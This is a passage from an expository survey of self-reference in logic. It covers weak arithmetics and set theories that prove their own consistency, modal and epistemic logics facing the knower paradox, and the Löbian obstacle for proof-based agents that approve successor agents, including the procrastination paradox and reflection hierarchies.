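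Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, treats multiplication as a relation between three numbers. For x and y other than 0, the relation "x times y is z" holds if, ignoring remainders, z divided by x is y and z − 1 divided by x is less than y. The theory can prove that 3 times 2 is 6, and that if x times y is z, then y times x is z. It cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which logicians call proving that multiplication is *total*. It does prove that addition is total.

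Two classes of sentences matter for the rest of the construction. An existential sentence, or Σ1 sentence, states that some number passes a finite check, as in "this program stops after some number of steps". A universal sentence, or Π1 sentence, states that every number passes one, as in "this program never stops". The statement that a theory is consistent is universal, because it states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. If we take Peano arithmetic as a source of outside knowledge, Willard's axioms are:

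- definitions of 0, 1, addition and doubling;
- a finite list of axioms that yields the result of every finite check;
- for each universal sentence φ, "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ";
- "no universal sentence and its negation both have proofs from all these axioms, including this one".

The third group of axioms lets the theory prove every universal theorem of Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem allows this because the axioms express trust in a different system. Willard constructs the last axiom by diagonalisation, and the same method gives the theory a knower sentence. These theories are therefore safe even though they allow self-reference.

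Slow growth makes this possible. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. A theory in which multiplication is total can therefore prove in a few lines that a number exists with far more digits than the proof has symbols. With addition alone, the proof needs at least about as many symbols as the number has digits.

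*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) gives a short argument showing how slow growth helps. Suppose that a proof of a contradiction from false universal axioms must have more digits than the smallest number for which one of the axioms fails. Suppose also that the theory with the consistency axiom is inconsistent, and let q be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction. All the other axioms are true, and the consistency axiom first fails at q, so q must have more digits than it has. This is impossible, so the theory is consistent.

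### The choice of proof method

The argument from slow growth works only for some methods of proof. Willard mostly uses semantic tableaux. To prove φ, we assume ¬φ and break it and the axioms into simpler parts, starting a new branch for each side of an "or". The proof is finished when every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, but they have no modus ponens, so we cannot prove a lemma once and reuse it, and some proofs become enormously longer.

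Lemmas can bring back fast growth. If every number v has a multiple 2 × v, then using this fact twice proves that every v has a multiple 4 × v. Using that lemma twice gives 16 × v, and repeating the process gives 256 × v. After n such steps, the multiplier is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the same as squaring 2 n times, although the theory proves only addition total. Each lemma has the form "for every v there is a w", which is more complex than a universal or an existential sentence. Willard found that a theory can allow universal and existential lemmas and still prove its own consistency, but cannot allow lemmas of this form.

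The table combines his results with earlier ones by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others. The negative entries hold for all theories of the usual kind, and the positive ones for at least some theories.

| Strongest operation the theory proves total | Proof method | Can it accept its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even adding 1 | Ordinary proofs, with modus ponens | Yes |
| Adding 1 | Ordinary proofs, with modus ponens | No |
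| Addition | Tableaux | Yes |
| Addition | Tableaux with universal and existential lemmas | Yes |
| Addition | Tableaux with lemmas of the form "for every v there is a w" | No |
| Multiplication | Tableaux | No |

Since these theories have fixed points, at least one of Löb's conditions must fail. Necessitation holds, because the theory can check any particular proof. In the version with universal and existential lemmas, positive introspection, □κ → □□κ, fails for a knower sentence κ. We can turn any proof of κ into a proof of ¬□κ by adding a fixed number of lines, so the code grows by a fixed number of digits, and repeated doubling shows that the longer code exists. Peano arithmetic proves that this always works, so the theory proves it too and has □κ → □¬□κ. If it also had □κ → □□κ, its consistency axiom would give ¬□κ, and a contradiction would follow as in the believer paradox.

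The reason is again that the theory cannot prove that large enough numbers exist. A proof that p codes a proof of κ has to describe and check p, which can take several times as many digits as p has. A number with three times as many digits as p is roughly p × p × p, and the theory cannot prove that every p has a cube.

A robot with such a theory could still do most everyday arithmetic. For any fixed bound, the theory can prove that any two numbers up to the bound have a product. Willard also shows that it can prove that two functions, which give the left and right halves of a product's digits, are total. Computers often store large products as two such halves. The restricted use of lemmas is a more serious limitation, since planners rely on results they have already proved.

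The robot's gain is also limited. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), Willard writes that he wants a system "comfortable with a built-in internal assumption about its own consistency", not one that proves its consistency in the most demanding sense. He compares this assumption to the instinctive confidence people have in their own thinking. The evidence that the theory is consistent is Willard's own proof, not the axiom. He gives this proof from outside the theory, assuming that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true.

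### A set theory that derives its own consistency

Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, wanted a more natural example, in which no axiom mentions proofs. His theory is about sets, and the number n is the set of all smaller numbers. It has four kinds of axiom:

- Sets with the same members are identical.
- For any set and any property that the language can express, the members with that property form a set.
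- Every set lies within some level of a hierarchy. The lowest level is empty, and each further level contains all subsets of the one before, so the levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 members and so on.
- 0 exists, 1 exists, 2 exists, and so on, with a separate axiom for each number.

The theory proves that the numbers a million and a million and one exist. But it does not prove that every number has a successor, so it does not rule out a largest number. Every finite set of its axioms is true in some finite universe.

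The consistency proof relies on this. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. Let n be the largest number whose existence it assumes. All the axioms it uses are true in the finite universe formed by level n + 1, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so the last line cannot be a contradiction.

This reasoning works in a theory where there may be a largest number only if the theory has enough sets to build the finite universe. It does, because the supposed proof has a code p, which is at least 2n in any ordinary numbering. If the number p exists, so does level p of the hierarchy, which contains the finite universe and enough other sets to define truth in that universe. Pakhomov carries out the argument in an arithmetic with exponentiation and then transfers the result to his set theory. The first three kinds of axiom are enough to prove that the whole theory is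 consistent.

The resulting theorem is that no number codes an ordinary proof, with modus ponens, of a contradiction from the theory's axioms. We know that the numbers never end, so we read this as full consistency. Within the theory it means less, because the theory does not prove that there is no largest number, and if there were one, the theorem would cover only proofs with codes up to that number.

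This theory also has fixed points. It can interpret R, an arithmetic even weaker than Robinson's Q, whose axioms are mostly particular facts such as 2 + 2 = 4, and Pakhomov notes that R proves the diagonal lemma. Necessitation holds because the code of every actual proof is a number that the theory proves to exist. So either distribution or positive introspection must fail. The usual argument for each builds a longer proof from given ones, and if there is a largest number, the longer proof may have no code. For example, φ → ψ and φ might both have proofs with codes so close to the largest number that the combined proof has no code. If we added the axiom that every number has a successor, Pudlák's theorem would apply, and the theory could no longer prove its own consistency unless it was inconsistent.

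### From consistency to general self-trust

A theory that proves its own consistency proves □φ → φ for one sentence, ⊥. Self-trust about every sentence would also require it to prove □κ → κ, where κ is the knower sentence. Montague's argument shows that this leads to a contradiction in any theory with necessitation and a knower sentence, whether or not distribution and positive introspection hold. Willard's and Pakhomov's theories have necessitation and a knower sentence, so neither can prove □φ → φ for every φ. A theory that did would have to lack either the knower sentence, as Presburger arithmetic does, or necessitation, in which case it would not prove □φ for some of its theorems φ.

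Willard extends his theories so that, besides their own consistency, they prove □φ → φ for every existential sentence φ. They cannot prove this for every universal sentence, because one of those sentences is κ, which states that no number codes a proof of κ. For universal sentences they have the weaker principle that if the theory proves that every u passes some check, then every u that has a square passes it.

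Applied to κ, the weaker principle states that the code of any proof of κ has no square. We know that every number has a square, so this amounts to full self-trust about κ, but the theory cannot prove this fact about squares, so the last step in deriving Montague's contradiction fails.

| Agent | Has a knower sentence | Attitude to its own consistency | Trusts itself about every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
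| Presburger arithmetic, with even numbers for theorems | No | Proves it | Yes |
| Willard's theories | Yes | Has it as an axiom | No, but about every existential sentence in the extended version |
| Pakhomov's theory | Yes | Proves it | No |
| Peano arithmetic | Yes | Cannot prove it | No |
| Smullyan's visitor of type 4, after the native's remark | Yes | Becomes inconsistent if he believes it | No, unless he is inconsistent |

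Pakhomov's theory contains arithmetic and a knower sentence, yet it proves its own consistency without becoming inconsistent. Smullyan's visitor becomes inconsistent if he believes in his own consistency, even though his reasoning uses no arithmetic. He is a reasoner of type 4, who by definition can always combine two beliefs and always notices what he believes. In a weak theory, combining two proofs or checking one requires a longer proof, and the theory may be unable to prove that this longer proof exists. Weak arithmetic therefore helps by making Löb's conditions fail, and a designer who gives a robot those conditions as axioms loses the benefit.

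### Classes of truths that an agent can know completely

A designer could also keep full arithmetic and limit what the robot claims to know. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino (2026), in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, ask for which classes of sentences an agent can know every truth without ever being wrong. They set three requirements:

- A computer can list the sentences that the agent knows.
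- Everything the agent knows is true.
- The agent knows every true sentence in the chosen class.

They assume nothing about distribution, introspection or necessitation. They prove that, if a computer can recognise which sentences belong to the class, such an agent is possible exactly when a computer can list the truths in the class. If the agent exists, we can list what it knows and keep only the sentences in the class, which leaves exactly the truths in the class. Conversely, if we have a list of those truths, an agent that knows just the sentences on the list meets the requirements.

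Existential sentences qualify, because a computer can list every true sentence of the form "this program stops" by running all programs in turn and recording those that stop. Peano arithmetic is an agent of this kind, because it proves every true existential sentence and, as far as anyone knows, nothing false.

Universal sentences do not qualify. If a computer can list what the agent knows, "the agent knows x" is existential, because it means that x is somewhere on the list. The knower sentence κ is therefore universal. As in the knower paradox, an agent that is never wrong cannot know κ, so κ is a true universal sentence that the agent does not know. Cantone and colleagues show that this result is equivalent to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for sound theories.

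More complex existential classes begin with "there is a number such that for every number …" and may continue with further alternations. κ does not have this form, so the argument for these classes instead uses a standard theorem about the complexity of arithmetical truth, which implies that no computer can list all the truths in any of them. The argument about κ can also be extended to these classes. Putting an idle "there is a number z such that" in front of a universal sentence places it in the more complex class without changing its meaning. If a computer could list that class's truths, it could therefore list all universal truths, which the argument about κ rules out.

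These results do not make any single universal truth unknowable. For example, if a class contains only the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, a computer can list the truths in that class by writing down that sentence. An agent can know many universal truths, but no error-free agent whose knowledge a computer can list knows them all.

The requirement that everything the agent knows is true belongs to the external view, since the agent need not accept it. Peano arithmetic and Willard's extended theories both prove all existential truths. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove, of any program that runs forever, that if Peano arithmetic proves the program stops, then the program stops. Each of Willard's extended theories can prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs for every program. For a universal conclusion, such as that a program will never drop a block,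 these theories have in general only the weaker principle about numbers with squares.

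## Logics of knowledge with weaker axioms

Weak arithmetic helps only because it makes some of Löb's conditions fail. A designer who writes the robot's principles as axioms can weaken them directly without restricting the robot's language or arithmetic. Ahrenbach takes this approach, arguing that people plainly understand self-referential sentences, so a logic for human-like agents has to accommodate them.

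He says that a logic *crashes* if its axioms yield Löb's theorem for one of its operators and that operator's accessibility relation is serial or reflexive. A serial relation gives the agent belief consistency, which contradicts Löb's theorem. S4, S5 and KD45 all crash by this test, as does a 1988 system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that treats knowledge and belief together. In that system, an agent that believes φ knows that it believes φ, and it believes everything it knows. It therefore believes that it believes φ, which is positive introspection.

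All four claims depend on adding Löb sentences that these logics lack. A model with a single world that is accessible from itself satisfies every axiom of all four logics, so none is inconsistent as published. Ahrenbach accepts that a defender can avoid the inconsistency by denying that the language contains Löb sentences, but he thinks the logic then no longer describes human-like agents. He calls a logic "Löb-safe" if each operator lacks a serial relation or at least one of Löb's conditions, and he counts the presence of Löb sentences among those conditions. Taken literally, this definition makes ordinary S4 Löb-safe, because S4 has no Löb sentences.

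### Two replacements

Ahrenbach gives up both kinds of introspection. He keeps factivity because he thinks giving it up would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. He keeps belief consistency because giving it up would turn a standard of correct reasoning into a description of confused people. His two logics, LSED-R and LSED-S, have separate operators for knowledge and belief, written K and B here.

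| Principle | Form |
|---|---|
| Distribution | the usual axiom, for both K and B |
| Factivity | Kφ → φ |
| Belief consistency | Bφ → ¬B¬φ |
| Knowledge entails belief | Kφ → Bφ |
| Necessitation | if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ |
| Reasonable Belief (LSED-R only) | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ |
| Supported Belief (LSED-S only) | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ |

Under Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle Bφ → BKφ, under which the agent believes that it knows everything it believes, because this principle would bring back positive introspection.

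He describes Supported Belief as the weaker of the two new axioms, but the two logics have the same theorems. Let m be the Moore sentence "φ, but I do not know φ". No agent can know m, so ¬Km is a theorem, and by necessitation so is K¬Km. Supported Belief, applied to m, then implies that the agent does not believe m. The agent therefore never believes both φ and ¬Kφ, as Reasonable Belief requires. Conversely, an agent that knows ¬Kφ also believes it, so Reasonable Belief implies Supported Belief.

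Ahrenbach uses countermodels to show that neither positive introspection nor Löb's axiom is a theorem for belief. The countermodel to positive introspection has four worlds. At world 1 the agent considers worlds 2 and 3 possible, at world 2 only world 2, and at worlds 3 and 4 only world 4. For knowledge, each world is also accessible from itself. If φ is false only at world 4, the agent at world 1 believes φ. At world 3 it does not believe φ, so at world 1 it does not believe that it believes φ.

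Ahrenbach's countermodel to Löb's axiom has two worlds. Only the second, where p is false, is accessible from either. Taken alone, the second world is the same as the single reflexive world, where Löb's axiom fails only because p has no Löb sentence. The accessibility relation is also serial, transitive and Euclidean, so the same model refutes Löb's axiom for KD45, which he says crashes. The model therefore cannot show that the new logics are safe once Löb sentences are present.

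### The knower sentence in a Löb-safe logic

Ahrenbach allows sentences of the form φ ↔ (Kφ → ψ). If ψ is a contradiction, this is the knower sentence, κ ↔ ¬Kκ. Montague's argument then applies to both of Ahrenbach's logics. Factivity and the fixed point yield ¬Kκ and hence κ, and necessitation then yields Kκ, which contradicts ¬Kκ. The argument does not use positive introspection, so dropping that principle does not avoid the contradiction.

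Allowing self-reference about belief but forbidding it about knowledge does not save the logics. The agent would then have only a sentence β with β ↔ ¬Bβ, "I do not believe this", but Reasonable Belief makes even this inconsistent.

| Line | Theorem | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bβ → B¬Bβ | The agent believes that β implies ¬Bβ |
| 2 | B¬Bβ → B¬Kβ | The agent believes that it knows only what it believes |
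| 3 | Bβ → ¬B¬Kβ | Reasonable Belief |
| 4 | ¬Bβ | Lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | β | Line 4 and the fixed point |
| 6 | Bβ | Necessitation, line 5, since knowledge entails belief |
| 7 | ⊥ | Lines 4 and 6 |

Reasonable Belief rules out Smullyan's peculiar reasoners, who believe something and believe that they do not believe it. The agent therefore believes, by necessitation, that it will never be peculiar. This same belief made Smullyan's visitor of type 3 inconsistent.

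If we remove knowledge and the axioms that mention it, belief still has distribution, belief consistency and necessitation. These are the laws of KD, and Kurahashi's Rosser predicate satisfies them even with all the fixed points of arithmetic. So an agent with only this belief operator can consistently hold that its beliefs do not contradict each other. But it cannot also believe Bφ → φ for every φ, because the first four lines of Thomason's derivation would then make both Bβ and B¬Bβ theorems. Necessitation would add BBβ, so the agent would believe both Bβ and ¬Bβ, which is a contradiction.

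### Factivity that the agent does not know

Montague's argument applies necessitation to κ, which we proved using factivity. The usual defence of necessitation is that the agent could follow our proof and so come to know its conclusion. Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, points out that this defence works only if the agent accepts the axioms we used. He therefore divides the axioms into global ones, which the agent accepts, and local ones, which are true but may not be known to the agent. Necessitation applies only to sentences proved without local axioms.

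In 1960, John Myhill restricted necessitation to purely arithmetical sentences. Alexander shows with an example why this is the wrong restriction. Goodstein's theorem is a truth about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Suppose we describe an agent that knows only what follows from Peano arithmetic, and we take as axioms both Goodstein's theorem and the statement that the agent does not know it. Both axioms are true, but the first is arithmetical, so Myhill's rule lets us derive that the agent knows it, which contradicts the second. Under Alexander's rule we make both axioms local, and no contradiction follows.

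In his main consistency theorem, Peano arithmetic, distribution and positive introspection are global, while factivity is local and covers every sentence, including κ. To prove it, he collects everything the agent accepts into a theory S, which contains the global axioms and □σ for every sentence σ in S. He interprets □φ as "φ follows from S". Everything in S is then true of the ordinary whole numbers, so whatever follows from S is also true, and factivity holds. Factivity is not in S. The knower sentence is true, but the agent does not know it.

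Alexander and Pedersen (2023) obtain a similar result without arithmetic in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*. They add an axiom, which the agent knows, stating that a sentence p is true exactly when the agent knows that p is false (p ↔ □¬p). A contradiction follows if the agent also knows every instance of factivity, but not if factivity is merely true.

For the proof, let T contain what the agent knows, including the equivalence but not factivity. All of T is true if p is true and the agent "knows" every sentence, so T does not imply ¬p. We then interpret □φ as "φ follows from T" and make p false. Since ¬p does not follow from T, □¬p is also false, and the equivalence holds. The rest of T is true as well, so everything the agent knows is true.

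Their method shows that the agent can know positive introspection too, provided that T also contains distribution and the agent's knowledge of logical truths. The method never works if T includes all instances of factivity or of negative introspection.

Alexander and Pedersen note that their solution departs from ordinary possible-worlds models, in which the agent knows any axiom that holds at every world. We can still picture a solution in such models if we require factivity only at the actual world. For the sentence κ ↔ ¬□κ, two worlds are enough. Both are accessible from the actual world, and neither is accessible from the second. If κ is true at the actual world and false at the second, the equivalence holds at both. Everything the agent knows at the actual world is true, but at the second world it "knows" every sentence, even contradictions. Because the agent at the actual world cannot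 exclude the second, it knows neither that it is factive nor that it is consistent.

Alexander finds that a standard formalisation of the surprise exam remains contradictory even if we drop factivity entirely. The students know that they will not know the date, and that anyone who knew a contradiction would know the date, so they know their own consistency. Following Kritchman and Raz, Alexander instead counts an exam as a surprise if the students either do not know the date or know a contradiction. The students can then know the whole announcement if there is more than one possible day.

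He also applies his method to a machine that reasons about its own program. Using Kleene's recursion theorem, he builds a machine that is truthful, meaning it is never wrong, and that knows its own code but does not know that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson had earlier built a truthful machine that knows it is truthful and knows that it has some code, but does not know which code it has. Under the assumptions about logic and arithmetic that both constructions share, a truthful machine cannot know both its exact code and its truthfulness, so a truthful robot that could read its own source code could not know that it is truthful.

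Alexander expects the objection that truth is part of the definition of knowledge, so that anyone who understands the word knows that □φ → φ. He replies, using a distinction Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture, that a mathematician may be convinced, perhaps by experience, that everything she can prove is true, and still be unable to prove it. This reply defends Alexander's description of the agent, but the agent still cannot use □φ → φ as a premise. His agent is Smullyan's modest reasoner, which lacks self-trust, seen by an observer who knows that it is reliable.

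### Trust in one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov's logic of proofs keeps factivity as a principle the agent accepts, but replaces □ with explicit proofs. The formula t:φ means "t is a proof of φ", and terms such as t record how the proof was built. Ghari presents the logic's axioms alongside those of S4.

| S4 | Logic of proofs |
|---|---|
| □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ) |
| □φ → φ | t:φ → φ |
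| □φ → □□φ | t:φ → !t:(t:φ) |
| if φ is a theorem, so is □φ | c:φ, for any axiom φ and constant c |

The term s·t stands for the proof we get by applying s to t. If t proves a statement, !t is a check that it does. A further axiom lets us combine two proofs into one that proves whatever either of them does. By Artemov's realization theorem, we can replace every □ in a theorem of S4 with a suitable term to get a theorem of the logic of proofs, and replacing the terms in any theorem of that logic with □ gives a theorem of S4.

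Peano arithmetic cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, but it can prove t:φ → φ for each particular t, because it can check whether t is a proof of φ. If t is a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem, and so is t:φ → φ. If t is not a proof of φ, Peano arithmetic proves ¬t:φ, which also implies t:φ → φ.

A sentence can refer to a particular proof of itself without causing a contradiction. Let δ be equivalent to "t is not a proof of δ". If t were a proof of δ, the theory could verify this and so refute δ, which would make the theory inconsistent. So in a consistent theory t is not a proof of δ, and the theory can prove δ by checking this. The new proof is different from t, so it does not make δ false.

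We have to quantify over proofs to state that a sentence has no proof. Melvin Fitting's quantified logic of proofs allows this, with ∃x x:φ for "φ has a proof". We can derive ∃x x:φ → φ from x:φ → φ for an arbitrary x, which is ordinary self-trust again. Ghari adds a knower sentence, κ ↔ ¬∃x x:κ, and repeats Montague's argument, whose first two steps yield κ. Every theorem in Fitting's logic has a proof term, so κ has one, which contradicts κ.

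Ghari also considers a weaker version, in which a theorem whose derivation generalises over proofs need not have a term. The first two steps still work, so both κ and the statement that κ has no proof are theorems. No contradiction follows, because "proof" in that statement no longer covers everything the system can derive. His consistency theorem covers only a version without constants, where not even the axioms have terms. All the principles of that version hold in a model where no term proves anything. He leaves open whether the weaker logic stays consistent when every suitable formula has a fixed point.

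Ghari reports that Walter Dean and Hidenori Kurokawa had argued independently against a principle that supplies a proof of a general statement when one term proves all its instances. As a reason for treating knowledge in terms of proofs, *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* argues that the knowledge in the paradox is more plausibly a "thick" notion, resembling mathematical provability, than a "thin" one that has nothing to do with evidence. Someone who accepts the thin notion could still reply that κ concerns whether the agent knows a sentence, however it came to know it, and that an account of one kind of proof doesn't answer that question.

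A robot with this logic can rely on any proof it has found, because it can inspect the proof. But it cannot derive, in a form it can use as its own proof, that every proof it might find later will be correct.

### Knowledge with numbered levels

Another way to keep factivity is to replace the single knowledge predicate with a series, K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. The principles for each predicate apply only to sentences whose knowledge predicates, if any, are lower in the series, so the principles for K₀ apply only to sentences with no knowledge predicate. C. Anthony Anderson proposed such a hierarchy for the knower paradox in 1983, after Tarski had done the same for truth.

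The diagonal lemma still provides a sentence κ₀ equivalent to ¬K₀(⌜κ₀⌝). But since κ₀ contains K₀, factivity for K₀ does not apply to it, so Montague's argument fails. To prove consistency, we can define the predicates in order, as in the layered model for regular sentences. K₀ applies to the true sentences with no knowledge predicates, K₁ applies to the true sentences with no knowledge predicate except K₀, and so on. In this model κ₀ is true, and the agent knows it at level 1 but not at level 0.

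At level 1, the robot can also know that all its level-0 knowledge is true, but it needs level 2 to know that its level-1 knowledge is true. Similarly, if we add a theory's consistency statement to it as an axiom, we need another axiom to prove that the new theory is consistent. The robot's language has no sentence for "Everything I know is true" that doesn't specify a level.

Gorbow finds such hierarchies hard to justify philosophically. He also objects that they block useful self-reference, and his main example is common knowledge. If φ is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so the statement that φ is common knowledge would have to contain a knowledge predicate that applies to the statement itself.

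Levels are also hard to assign in practice, as Saul Kripke pointed out in the case of truth. Suppose one robot reports, "Everything the other robot knows about the floor, I know too", and the other makes the same report about the first. If both reports count as knowledge about the floor, each report needs a higher level than the other.

### Factivity stated with a truth predicate

Gorbow's theory KT has a single knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence. It states factivity as one general sentence, ∀x(K(x) → True(x)), and keeps both necessitation and distribution. Its truth predicate comes from a theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, in which "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are, and so on for the other logical words. Two rules let us infer True(⌜φ⌝) from φ and φ from True(⌜φ⌝), but, as with necessitation, the premise must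 be a theorem.

From K(⌜κ⌝) we can therefore infer True(⌜κ⌝), but we cannot then infer κ, since True(⌜κ⌝) is an assumption here, not a theorem. So Montague's argument lacks the instance of factivity it starts from. For ordinary sentences, such as those about blocks, the theory proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, and so K(⌜φ⌝) → φ. Gorbow's agent also knows, by necessitation, that whatever it knows is true. This is the strongest form of self-trust, a single sentence that covers all the agent's knowledge, including its knowledge of that sentence.

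An argument like the believer paradox shows that KT is inconsistent with positive introspection for every sentence. Gorbow instead uses a similar principle, that if the agent knows that φ is true, it knows that it knows φ. He thinks this is also more realistic. An agent may know the sentence "0 = 0" without knowing that the name s refers to it. It then knows the sentence that s names, but need not know "s is true" or "I know s".

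Gorbow proves consistency by repeated revision. He takes a set of possible worlds, each accessible from itself, and chooses for each world a set of sentences that count as true there. At each world, the agent knows the sentences that count as true at every world accessible from it. He then works out which sentences hold at each world under this interpretation, lets those count as true in the next round, and repeats. Any finite collection of KT's axioms holds from some round onwards. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms and applications of the rules, no proof can end in a contradiction.

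In a model with one world, if κ counts as true in some round, the agent knows κ. This makes κ false, so κ does not count as true in the next round. The agent then does not know κ, so κ holds and counts as true again in the round after. K(⌜κ⌝) → True(⌜κ⌝) holds in every round, but K(⌜κ⌝) → κ fails in every second round. Therefore KT proves neither κ nor its negation.

The main weakness of the theory is that the alternation never settles into one interpretation. A theorem of Vann McGee shows that the Friedman–Sheard theory is ω-inconsistent, and so is KT, which contains it. This means that, for some property, the theory proves that some number has it, but also proves of each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it does not. These theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. Gorbow answers that any one proof uses only a finite part of the theory, and that part does have an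 interpretation in the ordinary numbers. That protects each calculation the robot makes, but no reading of "true" makes all its conclusions about the whole numbers true.

| Approach | The knower sentence | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrenbach's logics | Makes them inconsistent | Introspection, without gaining safety |
| Alexander's necessitation | True, but the agent does not know it | Knowledge of its own factivity |
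| Weaker quantified logic of proofs | A theorem without a proof term | Proof terms for some general theorems |
| Numbered levels | Known only at a higher level | Claims about all its knowledge at once |
| Gorbow's KT | Neither provable nor refutable | The step from "φ is true" to φ for some sentences |

In *Non-Classical Knowledge*, Jerzak (2017) keeps factivity, knowledge of factivity, and closure under simple logical steps, but gives up classical logic. He builds a consistent theory on Hartry Field's account of truth. In Field's logic we cannot conclude ¬□κ merely because □κ implies its own negation, so the first step of Montague's argument fails. A robot with this logic could accept □φ → φ for every φ and still reason classically about blocks. But before using proof by contradiction on a sentence about its own knowledge, it would have to establish that the sentence obeys classical logic.

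## Agents that must trust their own future proofs

A robot can often avoid asking whether all its conclusions will be true, because it can check each proof as it finds it. But it has to ask this when it decides whether to build another robot, which will act on proofs that nobody has found yet. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied agents that act only on proofs and want to build successors that do the same. They called these "tiling" agents because one design repeats from generation to generation, like tiles across a floor.

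### Approving a successor

Suppose the robot's goal G is that nobody ever drops the white block. The robot reasons in a theory T and takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. One possible action is to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. For simplicity, each robot takes only one action. The robot could try to approve the successor as follows.

1. It reads the successor's program and proves that the successor takes an action b only if T proves b → G.
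2. It concludes that, whatever the successor does, T proves that doing it leads to G.
3. It concludes that whatever the successor does really will lead to G.

Step 3 requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b, where □ means "T proves". By Löb's theorem, if T proves this for some b, it also proves b → G. The robot could therefore approve its successor in this way only if T already proved that every action, including throwing the block out of the window, leads to G.

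Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the same failure in an agent that compares expected utilities. Their agent has a default action for each observation and a "suggester", a clever component it does not fully trust. It follows a suggestion only if the suggester proves that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. To approve a successor that works the same way, the agent needs to know that such proofs are correct. If its theory proved that its own proofs are correct, it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default policy the worst available.

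The claim in step 3 has to cover proofs that the successor will find in situations its builder did not foresee. A robot without quotation cannot express the claim that everything its successor will ever prove is true. If its goal is fixed, a weaker claim is enough, because the robot can generalise over actions just as a regular sentence generalises over blocks. But step 1 also requires it to reason about a program that searches through strings for a proof, and the diagonal lemma holds for a theory that can do this.

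### Why some distrust is useful

If the designers add the missing claim to T as an axiom about T itself, T becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate how such a robot could go wrong with a story. The robot's goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons: "If I wait, then next time I will either press the button or have found an argument that it will still get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can wait." It reasons this way at every step, so it never presses the button.

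Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The robot's argument depends only on how much it trusts its later self, not on how it stores or checks proofs. A robot that reasons in ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what solves the paradox in ZFC. A good workaround for the obstacle should let a robot approve sensible successors without letting it put off its task forever.

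### Three generations of a descending chain

Löb's theorem does not stop one theory from having axioms which state that whatever a different theory proves is true. Let T₀ be a theory the designers trust, such as ZFC with some facts about the floor. Let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", for every formula φ, and let T₂ be T₁ with the corresponding axioms about T₁. Robot 2 acts on proofs in T₂, robot 1 on proofs in T₁, and robot 0 on proofs in T₀.

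Robot 2 considers switching on Robot 1. It proves from Robot 1's program that Robot 1 will act only if T₁ proves that the action leads to G. Robot 2's axioms state that whatever T₁ proves is true, so Robot 2 approves without knowing what Robot 1 will do.

Robot 1 could move a block, but it decides to switch on Robot 0 instead. It needs a proof in T₁ that this leads to G, and it finds one by the same argument, using its trust in T₀. Robot 2 did not have to foresee this decision, because it had already approved every action that Robot 1 could justify in T₁.

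Robot 0 can still move blocks if T₀ proves that doing so is safe. But to justify switching on a copy of itself, it needs T₀ to prove that whatever T₀ proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules this out if T₀ is consistent.

The robots also become weaker reasoners. Suppose a machine on the floor will drop the white block if it ever finds a contradiction in T₀, and is otherwise harmless. Robots 2 and 1 can prove that switching the machine on is safe, but Robot 0 cannot unless T₀ is inconsistent.

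| Robot | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses | Can prove the machine safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ | Yes |
| 1 | T₁ | T₀ | Yes |
| 0 | T₀ | Neither T₀ nor anything stronger | No |

A longer chain of theories only delays the last rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times. A robot that accepts all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can give its successor Tₙ for any n, but only n rewrites remain after that.

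### Chains that never end

The numbering can also run upwards, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that Gödel's theorem rules out circles, in which each theory proves the next consistent and the last proves the first consistent, but not endless sequences.

Albert Visser found a way to build an infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next. Each Tₙ contains the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", with an exception if some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF. If ZF is consistent, the exception never applies, and each Tₙ can prove this for its own n by checking finitely many numbers. It therefore fully trusts Tₙ₊₁.

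If ZF is inconsistent, the exception applies from some n onwards, and T₀ amounts to finitely many layers of trust on top of a weak arithmetic. ZF can prove that such a theory is consistent, so ZF proves that at least one of ZF and T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify this and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too.

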